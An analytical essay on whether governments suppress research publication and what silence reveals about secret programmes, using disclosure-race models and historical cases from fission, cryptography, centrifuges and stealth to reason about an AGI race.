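If the leader gains 1.5 months from reading the rival's papers, the rival's laboratories gain only one month from reading each other's, and no third state is involved, the left side is negative. The leader would not want the papers stopped even if it could stop them secretly and without effort. This is likely when the leader has more chips than the rival and can apply a new method faster than its inventors can.

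The leader's preference changes when it has little left to learn from published research. Suppose g falls to 0.5 months because the leader already knows most of what the papers contain, while the rival's laboratories save three months by sharing. Stopping publication would then be worth 2.5 months to the leader. With q at 0.1 and x at 6, the expected loss from trying is 0.6 months, so the attempt would be worthwhile if success were certain. If the chance of success were only one in ten, the expected gain would fall to 0.25 months and the attempt would not be worthwhile. A state with little power over foreign laboratories therefore has little reason to try, even when it would like them to stop publishing.

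Third states can also make stopping publication worthwhile, because an open Chinese method might bring a well-funded third country into a race that it could not have joined alone. In the example where the leader wanted the papers to continue, if it also values keeping third states out at two months, stopping the papers becomes worth 1.5 months. The leader could also give a respectable public reason for objecting, such as terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities, without mentioning any programme of its own, which keeps q low.

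A useful Chinese paper is therefore even weaker evidence about an American programme than Washington's lack of power suggests.

### What the models of disclosure add

Economists have modelled a similar choice for firms racing to patent an invention. Baker and Lichtman, with Kate Kraus (2000), find that a firm behind in the race may publish to stop its rival from getting the patent, but only if it has little chance of winning. A firm in the lead may publish to make the race look unprofitable so that its rival quits.

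*Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) explains why even a firm that wants a patent may give information away. To be patented, an invention has to improve on what is publicly known. Publishing raises that standard, so an invention that would have qualified before no longer does, and the race continues. *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) applies this to a race with several stages. Firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning, because publication sets both firms back and gives the trailing firm a chance to catch up.

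Bar's result that competitors publish when they are behind depends on patent law, so it doesn't support the argument that a state that allows publication is probably not about to win. A patent office can refuse a patent because somebody published a similar invention first, but earlier publication wouldn't prevent a state from using AGI. Publishing a method may help a trailing state in other ways, for instance by attracting developers, but it can't raise the standard the leader has to meet.

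*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) comes closer, because the leader in its model worries about helping its rival. Two firms compete, and the leader has a promising early result. If it discloses the result, a weaker follower can close part of the gap, but the follower also learns that the leader is committed and may give up. Gill's possible examples include Boeing's announcements about its 7E7 airliner, which described new materials years before the aircraft was due in service.

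The leader's choice depends on the cost of finishing and the strength of competition. When competition is weak and finishing costs are moderate, the leader abandons a poor result, discloses a fairly good one to deter the follower, and often keeps a very good one secret because disclosure would help the follower too much. When finishing is cheap and competition is not too strong, the leader stays silent because the follower will continue anyway and disclosure could only help it. When competition is strong and finishing costs are moderate, the leader also stays silent, because the follower already takes silence to mean that the leader is carrying on.

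A race for AGI between governments that won't give up looks most like the cases in which Gill's leader stays silent. But silence harms the leader in his model less than it would harm a state. The leader suppresses only its own result, so it loses nothing through other laboratories failing to share, and d is zero. Both firms also know from the start that the leader has reached the intermediate stage, so silence can't reveal a hidden project. Under the rule for the home case, a leader that faces neither harm should suppress anything that helps a rival at all.

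*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that divide their resources between developing a product directly and looking for a new technology that would speed up development. A firm that finds the technology can disclose or conceal it. Very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure and slow innovation overall. Under this model, AI companies that expect AGI to be worth trillions would hide important methods without any government order.

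In *The IAEA Solution*, by contrast, a leading state deliberately shares some technical discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. This gives a state with a strong programme a reason to be open, but the laggard has to know which technology it is agreeing to give up, so the bargain hardly suits a programme whose existence is secret.

Another group of models deals with what racers know about each other's abilities. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a randomly set level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and skill varies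 over a range one and a half times as wide as that of precautions. The formulas then give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's skill, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if both know both.

In the model, ignorance is always the safest condition, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile. When skill is public, a leader with a larger lead over the second team takes more precautions. A cautious state might therefore suppress method papers to keep enough of a lead to be careful. But the model doesn't include such papers, because it changes what teams know about one another without changing what they can build. It fits publishing test scores much better than publishing a training method.

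*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar trade-off between safety and performance to states introducing a dangerous military technology. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have reason to compete harder.

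The rule for the home case left out the possibility that a rival might learn of the programme, conclude that it was hopelessly behind and slow down, as the follower sometimes does in Gill's model. In that case x would be negative, and exposure would help the leader. But a government that expected this would have good reason to announce its programme, so one that keeps its programme secret to protect its lead probably expects the rival to speed up.

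## Fission research from 1939 to 1945

People who use open publication as evidence about secret programmes usually have the atomic bomb in mind. American physicists stopped publishing on uranium fission in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded from their silence that the United States had a secret bomb project. He was right, but physicists rather than officials had organised the silence, and they began it when the US government was spending almost nothing on uranium. Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project before Flyorov reached his conclusion.

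### Szilard's request and Joliot's refusal

Fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus such as uranium's, was discovered in December 1938. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. By then, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions for more than five years. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a pact he proposed in 1935, under which nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic.

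On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris. He warned that fission might make bombs possible and said he would send a cable if American physicists agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot about his own fission work and said nothing about secrecy. No cable had arrived by the time Joliot's group reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons.

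Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to hold the papers. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results secret, but went along with it.

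Joliot decided to publish. Weart reconstructs the reasons from the cables and the memories of Joliot's colleagues. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The group expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A press release had also wrongly credited an American team with announcing the French discovery first, so secrecy seemed too late.

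On 22 April *Nature* printed the group's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three scientists wrote to the authorities.

Szilard was trying to stop scientists in another country from publishing, without a state behind him. He had no more authority over the Paris group than Washington has over a Chinese laboratory. But he had some advantages that Washington would lack, since only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment and both feared Hitler. Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success", and that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Even so, a single refusal ended it, because the Columbia physicists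 saw no point in keeping quiet alone.

### How American physicists stopped publishing

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began to withhold fission research, but Americans continued to publish. The US government had a small uranium committee, but it left secrecy to the physicists. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

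In February 1940 Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element capable of fission. This was plutonium, which later fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to delay publication.

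On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step in the process Turner had predicted. Neither had seen the connection between their work and fission. Scientists protested from as far away as Britain, where fission researchers were already keeping their own work secret.

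The authors missed the importance of these two papers, so a censor with less training would probably have missed it too. But the protests show that other specialists recognised it at once, so a panel of working physicists had a good chance of catching what individual authors overlooked.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a panel under the National Research Council to review fission papers before publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, describes how it worked. Journal editors who were unsure whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of a wider committee that covered all fields of military interest. Breit usually circulated the paper to the five other members of his uranium subcommittee, then told the editor their decision. The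 subcommittee let harmless papers through. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Weart says the physicists ran this system "with no government participation". That is nearly true, but one member of the subcommittee, Lyman Briggs, headed two government bodies, the Bureau of Standards and the uranium committee. Participation was voluntary, and Smyth congratulated American scientists on their complete cooperation. Little of this was suppression in the strict sense of state action against an author's wishes.

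No published total of the papers that Breit's panel handled seems to exist. The best figure comes from APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, listed 18 letters and articles that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. The list leaves out papers that the panel approved and work that physicists never wrote up, and it may not cover other journals. A historian could attempt a fuller count from the American Institute of Physics' *Physical Review records*, which include Breit's and Tate's correspondence on withheld papers from 1940 to 1947. The total was probably never large, since Smyth says that submissions to the panel almost stopped once most physicists had joined war work.

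### Which countries went quiet, and when

Physicists mostly did not stop publishing at about the time their governments made large commitments, which suggests that silence is not a good sign of a programme close to a bomb.

| Country | When open fission papers largely stopped | State effort at that time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | September 1939 | Army project just starting | No crash programme |
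| Britain | September 1939 | Early experiments | Decision to build a bomb by September 1941 |
| United States | From June 1940 | About $6,000 for materials | Decision to expand in December 1941 |
| Soviet Union | 1941 | No bomb programme | Small programme from late 1942 |

The US Army and Navy had set aside the $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941, according to Smyth, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. Anyone who took the American silence of summer 1940 as proof of a huge bomb project would have been about eighteen months early. The silence may also have looked less sudden to readers than it did to Breit. In *Openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who wrote after the war that free research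 in their field "ceased abruptly in 1941".

German scientists had published the discovery of fission, but they stopped publishing soon after the war began. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg's recollection that the army assigned a number of nuclear physicists to the problem as early as September 1939. A state project did lie behind the German silence, but it never came close to a bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on lessons for AI, the Nazi leadership decided against a crash programme in 1942, partly because it expected the work to take three to four years and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Allied scientists believed until Germany surrendered that they were racing a German bomb. They had evidence besides the journals, since by April 1940 the American uranium committee had heard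 that a large section of a Berlin institute was working on uranium. From that evidence they could correctly infer that a project existed, but not how far it had got.

Soviet physicists kept publishing the longest. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without a neutron striking them. Weart cites a Soviet article on moderators, a component of reactors, from as late as 1941. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, the papers of 1939 and 1940 later convinced researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any other country's. But a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books described the field as not very strong and held back by slow access to Western results. Holloway could use Soviet documents and interview the scientists,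 so his account is probably more reliable than RAND's judgement from the papers, since good papers can make a country's physics look stronger than it is.

Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because the physicists had left for other war work. Soviet journals therefore had little fission research to print during the months when the country had no programme.

None of these four countries had a large bomb programme while its physicists were publishing freely on fission. Silence was a less reliable sign, because it could come before a large programme, accompany a weak one or mean that research had stopped. This supports the argument from open publication, but four countries in one war are a small sample, and the war gave every scientist a reason to keep quiet.

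### What the graphite measurement was worth

The most valuable result that the Americans withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor using ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious candidate, provided it absorbed few enough. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that it did. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group's work, later asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

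In Germany, Walther Bothe and a colleague made their own measurements of carbon and reported in January 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. Their result was wrong, but the German project gave up on graphite and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen found in heavy water, and never obtained enough of it. If Fermi and Anderson had published, German physicists would have had a good reason to check Bothe's result. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

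The silence clearly kept useful information from Germany, but its effect on the war is much less certain. Even with a graphite reactor, Germany would have been short of the time, labour and materials to build a bomb. But German leaders might have expected a bomb to take less time if their physicists had known that graphite worked.

Withholding the American figure also affected friendly countries. After the fall of France, Joliot's collaborators brought their preference for deuterium to Britain, and British scientists came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the American figure could have changed the direction of their work too. In terms of the decision rule for suppression, withholding this result greatly hindered the rival but also somewhat hindered the leader's own side.

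Nobody in New York could have known how valuable the secret would become, because Bothe made his mistake months after Pegram's request. Szilard wanted to withhold the figure because it bore directly on whether a reactor would work. A censor can judge a paper's relevance in that way, but can't foresee what mistake a rival will make without it.

### Flyorov's inference and the spies

Flyorov was well placed to notice the missing papers because he had recently made a discovery about fission himself. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was serving as a lieutenant in 1942 when some foreign journals reached him. They no longer carried articles on nuclear topics, and he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb.

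He may also have noticed that no American replied to his paper on spontaneous fission. Ptak, a bookseller who writes on the history of science, repeats a claim that the lack of replies helped convince the Soviets that Americans were developing the bomb. But Ptak also points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler gave Americans another reason not to reply.

Flyorov's conclusion was correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than the story suggests. By 1942 most American physicists were doing war work, and many had stopped writing papers. The censorship was also public. *Time* magazine reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice. Someone who knew all this would have expected fewer papers on many subjects. The complete disappearance of a subject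 as active as fission was still suspicious, and easier to notice than 18 missing papers scattered over several years. But Flyorov is famous because he guessed right, and there is little record of readers who drew wrong conclusions from missing papers.

Georgy Flerov first wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile *Georgy Flerov*.

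Soviet intelligence had earlier and better information. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's research, says that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941, seven months before Flyorov's letter, that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Moscow also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. Holloway thinks the report almost certainly came from John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies.

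Accounts differ on how much Flyorov's letter to Stalin mattered. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* attributes the Kremlin's new interest in nuclear scientists to the spies' secret reports. A note by the Wilson Center, an American research institution, says that Stalin's own scientists and the intelligence both pushed him to start a programme. The New York Review of Books says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. The timing and content of the intelligence suggest that it mattered more than the letter. Flyorov had made a technical case for a bomb in a separate letter to Kurchatov, but he could only infer that a foreign project existed. The spies had direct reports of one, along with a British committee's finding that a bomb was feasible. At most, Flyorov's letter to Stalin probably reinforced a decision that Stalin would have taken anyway.

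That decision was a small one. The programme that began in late 1942 and early 1943 was short of uranium and equipment, and Kurchatov, its leader, later pleaded with the head of the secret police for more support. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. The American silence therefore revealed little that spies had not already found, and it did not speed up the Soviet bomb much during the war. A rich country at peace could respond to a similar warning far more quickly than one fighting off an invasion.

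### Why the same silence would be harder to arrange in AI

The American system worked partly because nearly all important physics papers in the country passed through Tate's office, so he could identify anyone studying fission neutrons. AI researchers often post papers online as preprints, before any journal has reviewed them. They can also publish on a company website or release a model's weights. Anyone attempting what Breit did would now have to reach authors before they posted anything, and Scher estimates that there are at least thousands of them.

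A government could use powers that Breit lacked, such as orders to the companies with the most chips, but small groups could still publish.

Commercial laboratories also have different reasons to publish or keep quiet. Szilard feared that silence would harm young physicists who had not yet established a reputation, and he suggested paying them extra. Breit could offer physicists author credit later, but delayed credit is worth much less to a company that needs customers now. Companies also keep methods secret to protect their profits, which university physicists in 1939 had little reason to do. Silence is therefore weaker evidence in AI than it was in fission research.

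Some of the withholding in AI resembles what the physicists did. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of what it could do to widely used software, a decision much like Szilard's to withhold his reactor paper. An outsider would have been wrong to treat either decision as a sign of state control.

War made the physicists' agreement possible. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". AI laboratories in peacetime are closer to the position of the physicists in spring 1939, when Szilard's plan failed. If a government wanted them to stop publishing, it would probably have to order them to, and some of those ordered might talk about it.

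Chinese readers know Flyorov's story too. Liu's article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅*, describes how the halt in journal papers revealed the Manhattan Project. A government that had learned from this would avoid stopping all publication on a subject and try to withhold only the equivalents of the graphite measurement.

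## Secret leads in cryptography, uranium centrifuges and stealth aircraft

The American government did something close to this in cryptography. From 1974 it kept one code-breaking method unpublished for about sixteen years. During that time it published the cipher that IBM had designed to resist the method.

### One method locked in IBM's safes

The cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for banks and other businesses. DES scrambles a message in repeated rounds, each of which replaces small groups of bits using fixed tables called S-boxes. In 1974 IBM researchers found a general way to attack ciphers of this type, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Some differences in the output turn up more often than others, and with enough pairs they reveal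 parts of the key.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, asked IBM to keep the method secret. *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Walter Tuchman of IBM, who said his team numbered its documents and locked them in safes: "They said do it. So I did it." It is unclear whether anyone at IBM badly wanted to publish, so this may not be suppression in the strict sense.

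The S-boxes were public, but outsiders could see that the reasons for choosing them were missing. The choices made the cipher stronger, though critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. The NSA did weaken the cipher, but by shortening the key. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), it tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all was 256 times quicker than with a 64-bit key.

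In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which they had discovered independently. They found that DES resisted it far better than a cipher with randomly chosen S-boxes would have, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about the attack. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explaining that DES's safeguards meant an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text, about a million gigabytes. Evidence of the secret lead had therefore been public since the 1970s, but outsiders could recognise it only by rediscovering the method, which ended the lead.

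The suppression did some harm at home. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the designers of many later ciphers had relied on rough rules with no theory behind them, and that the new attack worked on many such ciphers. American companies were presumably among those that built or bought weak products as a result. But in the 1970s few people outside government worked on ciphers, and the NSA had only one company to persuade. Both factors in the rule for the home case, the loss to the state's own side and the chance of exposure, were therefore small.

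### A British discovery that Americans made again

The older kind of cipher, such as DES, requires both parties to share a secret key before they start. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key for decrypting it. A related technique, key exchange, lets two strangers agree on a secret number even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

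A small example shows how little a reader needs besides the paper. Two people openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. One secretly picks 4, calculates 5⁴ and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 4. The other secretly picks 3, calculates 5³ and sends the remainder, which is 10. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. The first gets 18 from 10⁴ and the second gets 18 from 4³, so they share a secret neither has sent. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no one knows a practical way for an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer to work out the secret.

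Mathematicians at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA, found all of this first.

| Idea | At GCHQ, in secret | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical system based on large prime numbers, now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
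| Key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Ellis got the idea in 1969 from a secret wartime paper by Bell Labs, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* explains that in the Bell Labs scheme, the receiver adds noise to the telephone line and then subtracts it, so the sender needs no key. Ellis proved that something similar was possible with encryption but had no practical way to do it. Cocks found one three years later.

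GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when it began to release six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim. GCHQ had led in practical methods for between two and four years, but it kept that lead secret for more than two decades.

This case is a direct counterexample to the argument from open publication. Britain already had public-key cryptography in secret by 1977, but someone using that argument at the time would have concluded that no state did, because such a state would never have let American academics publish something so useful. For Britain this was a foreign case, since GCHQ had no authority over Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and any public objection would have hinted at what it knew.

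Outsiders also could not have noticed missing British papers. Physicists had been publishing dozens of articles on fission, so Flyorov could see that they had disappeared. But academic cryptography barely existed before 1976, so GCHQ's silence did not stand out.

### What the NSA tried at home

The American government had authority over the academics, and at least one of its agencies objected. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". This suggests that the NSA already knew the technique, perhaps from GCHQ, but it could also mean only that the agency thought such work should be secret.

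The NSA had already missed a chance to stop RSA. It reviewed cryptography grant applications for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, and had approved the one from Rivest that later paid for the work. According to the NSA history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Censoring research at the proposal stage is hard because the reviewer has to recognise a discovery that nobody has made yet.

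In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, to warn that articles on cryptography might break arms export laws. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

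The letter still had some effect. Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium in October. Stanford's lawyer thought it was legal for them to speak, but he advised the students not to, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The students stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks. Nobody prosecuted him, and the papers were already circulating widely. When *Scientific American* described RSA that August, RSA's inventors offered to mail a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

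Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, hoping to stay out of trouble. They wouldn't tell him, and a list of those subjects would have shown what the agency cared about.

The government next turned to patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. In the same month it sent a similar order to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the order didn't state who had wanted it or why. Davida and Nicolai's group protested, newspapers took up their cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

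Even the NSA's own experts disagreed about whether the scrambler should be kept secret. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes another internal history, which the agency had just declassified. The divisions responsible for research and for protecting American communications both opposed the secrecy order. One of their senior officials pointed out that Nicolai used well-known techniques in the public domain. The division responsible for eavesdropping disagreed, and Inman chose secrecy, deciding to "err on the side of national security".

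Inman then asked for a law to control cryptographic research, like the one for atomic secrets, but Congress had no interest in passing it. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, quotes his complaint that the government had "too little" power over such work.

The NSA had to rely on persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and one NSA lawyer recommended that authors send their manuscripts to the agency when they submitted them to journals. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors.

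The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's panel on fission, except that its reviewers worked inside the secret programme and so knew what it needed to protect. Even so, Wallerstein reports that the agency worried most about a "blockbuster" paper reaching the public before anyone had assessed the damage. The scheme lasted about a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

Outsiders could see most of this, since *Science* and the *New York Times* covered the Meyer letter, but they could not tell from it whether the NSA was ahead. An agency that reads foreign messages would want to stop good encryption from spreading whether or not it had invented public-key cryptography first. Similarly, if a government blocked an AI paper that could help people carry out cyberattacks, outsiders could not conclude that it had a secret programme, because it would have a reason to block the paper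 even without one.

Inman later concluded that publication had done less damage than he feared, because foreign users adopted the new methods slowly and often made mistakes with them. He had also underestimated what his own side would lose by secrecy. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want strong encryption to reach American companies quickly, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter.

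### Washington asks its allies to classify the centrifuge

Around 1960 the United States persuaded two other countries to stop publishing research on uranium centrifuges. This is the clearest case of a state stopping publication abroad, but the United States was not protecting a lead of its own.

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs a much higher proportion. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, and gas richer in uranium-235 can be drawn off nearer the middle. Each machine raises the proportion only slightly, so engineers link thousands in a cascade. The Manhattan Project gave up on the method because its machines kept breaking down.

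The Soviet Union captured German and Austrian scientists after the war and solved many of the centrifuge's problems in secret. One of those scientists, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956 and attended a meeting in Amsterdam the next year. He was astonished to find the West so far behind, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. The Soviets had not let him take any notes, but he remembered the design and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. Western readers could not have learned of the Soviet lead from journals, and Moscow lost it by letting Zippe leave, not by publishing.

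In *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, an internal memorandum of December 1959, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged West German and Dutch centrifuge technology to be at least as advanced as American technology. The commission's 1960 staff report, *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation*, considered both controlling the technology and collaborating with the Europeans on it.

Washington worried about third countries. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) presents a study by the contractor Union Carbide, which found that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that a small plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the existing method. It also gives Union Carbide's estimates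 of how long different countries would need to produce bomb material: about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for one such as Israel or Brazil, and eight, with outside help, for one such as Egypt. In the rule for foreign cases, the gain to third states was almost Washington's only motive.

American power over German research had shrunk by 1960. In 1954, when the Western Allies still had occupation powers in West Germany, the United States had blocked the sale of three small German centrifuges to Brazil, but Brazil bought them after the occupation ended. Now Washington could only ask, and officials had mixed expectations. One State Department official, Arthur Hartman, predicted that German industry might tell both governments "to go to hell".

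An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and was surprised to find the Germans willing to classify their centrifuge work. The Americans brought a guide listing what to classify, including the design of cascades and any new machine whose rim moved at 400 metres per second or more. They did not try to withdraw what German scientists had already published, which included data on gas flow and cascades. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, thought secrecy might still be worthwhile because the practical know-how was not yet public.

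The German diplomat Karl Carstens feared that if West German scientists suddenly stopped publishing, people would suspect the country of secretly building a bomb, which it had promised not to do. That suspicion would have been wrong, since the Germans had classified the work to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. A sudden lack of publications can therefore mislead outsiders about why research is secret.

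The secret talks soon leaked to a trade newsletter. On 11 October 1960 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* both carried front-page stories about a cheaper route to the bomb, and two days later the German government confirmed that it had classified the work and blamed American pressure. The Dutch followed in early 1961. The world learned from the leaks that the centrifuge was worth having, which was the opposite of what Washington wanted. China, one of the countries that worried the senators briefed on the centrifuge, had already received the technology from Moscow without the Americans knowing.

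The agreement restricted new research, and Washington still supported it in 1967, but it is hard to say how much it delayed anyone. According to an account by Scott Kemp that the National Security Archive cites, an American team of no more than 15 people, working from the Soviet design, had a cascade running within 15 months. This implies that good designs were well worth protecting, but also that a small team could do a great deal once it had them. Secrecy kept the designs out of journals, but in the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the technology, and his network later supplied Iran.

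Washington's success depended on conditions it would not have with China. West Germany and the Netherlands were military allies, shared its fear that more states would get nuclear weapons, and had the means to classify research at home. The Germans said they could not legally classify their work if the British or Dutch left theirs open, so all three countries had to agree. McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that control might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying". The Commission was prepared to consider leaving its own centrifuge research unclassified if the allies refused.

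### The Soviet paper behind stealth aircraft

Pyotr Ufimtsev joined a Moscow radio-engineering institute in 1954 and began to work out how radio waves scatter from objects. Radar detects an aircraft by the waves that bounce back from it. Older calculations assumed that the electric currents radar produces on a surface were smooth. As IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains, Ufimtsev added the irregular currents near edges. His method let designers estimate, before building anything, how much of a radar signal a shape would send back.

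Ufimtsev (2014) dates the theory's name to his 1962 talk at a Soviet symposium and his book of the same year. Although the institute belonged to the Defence Ministry, officials let the work be published because they saw no significant military or economic value in it. Soviet aircraft designers largely ignored it too.

The US Air Force translated Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* into English. The translation was an unclassified report with a 1971 document number, available from a government service that distributed technical reports to the public. Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, saw that he could use the method to calculate the radar reflection of a whole aircraft. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* reports that Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design works, credited the Soviet work in his memoirs with the idea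 behind stealth. Rich dated its publication to 1966, while Ufimtsev dates it to 1962.

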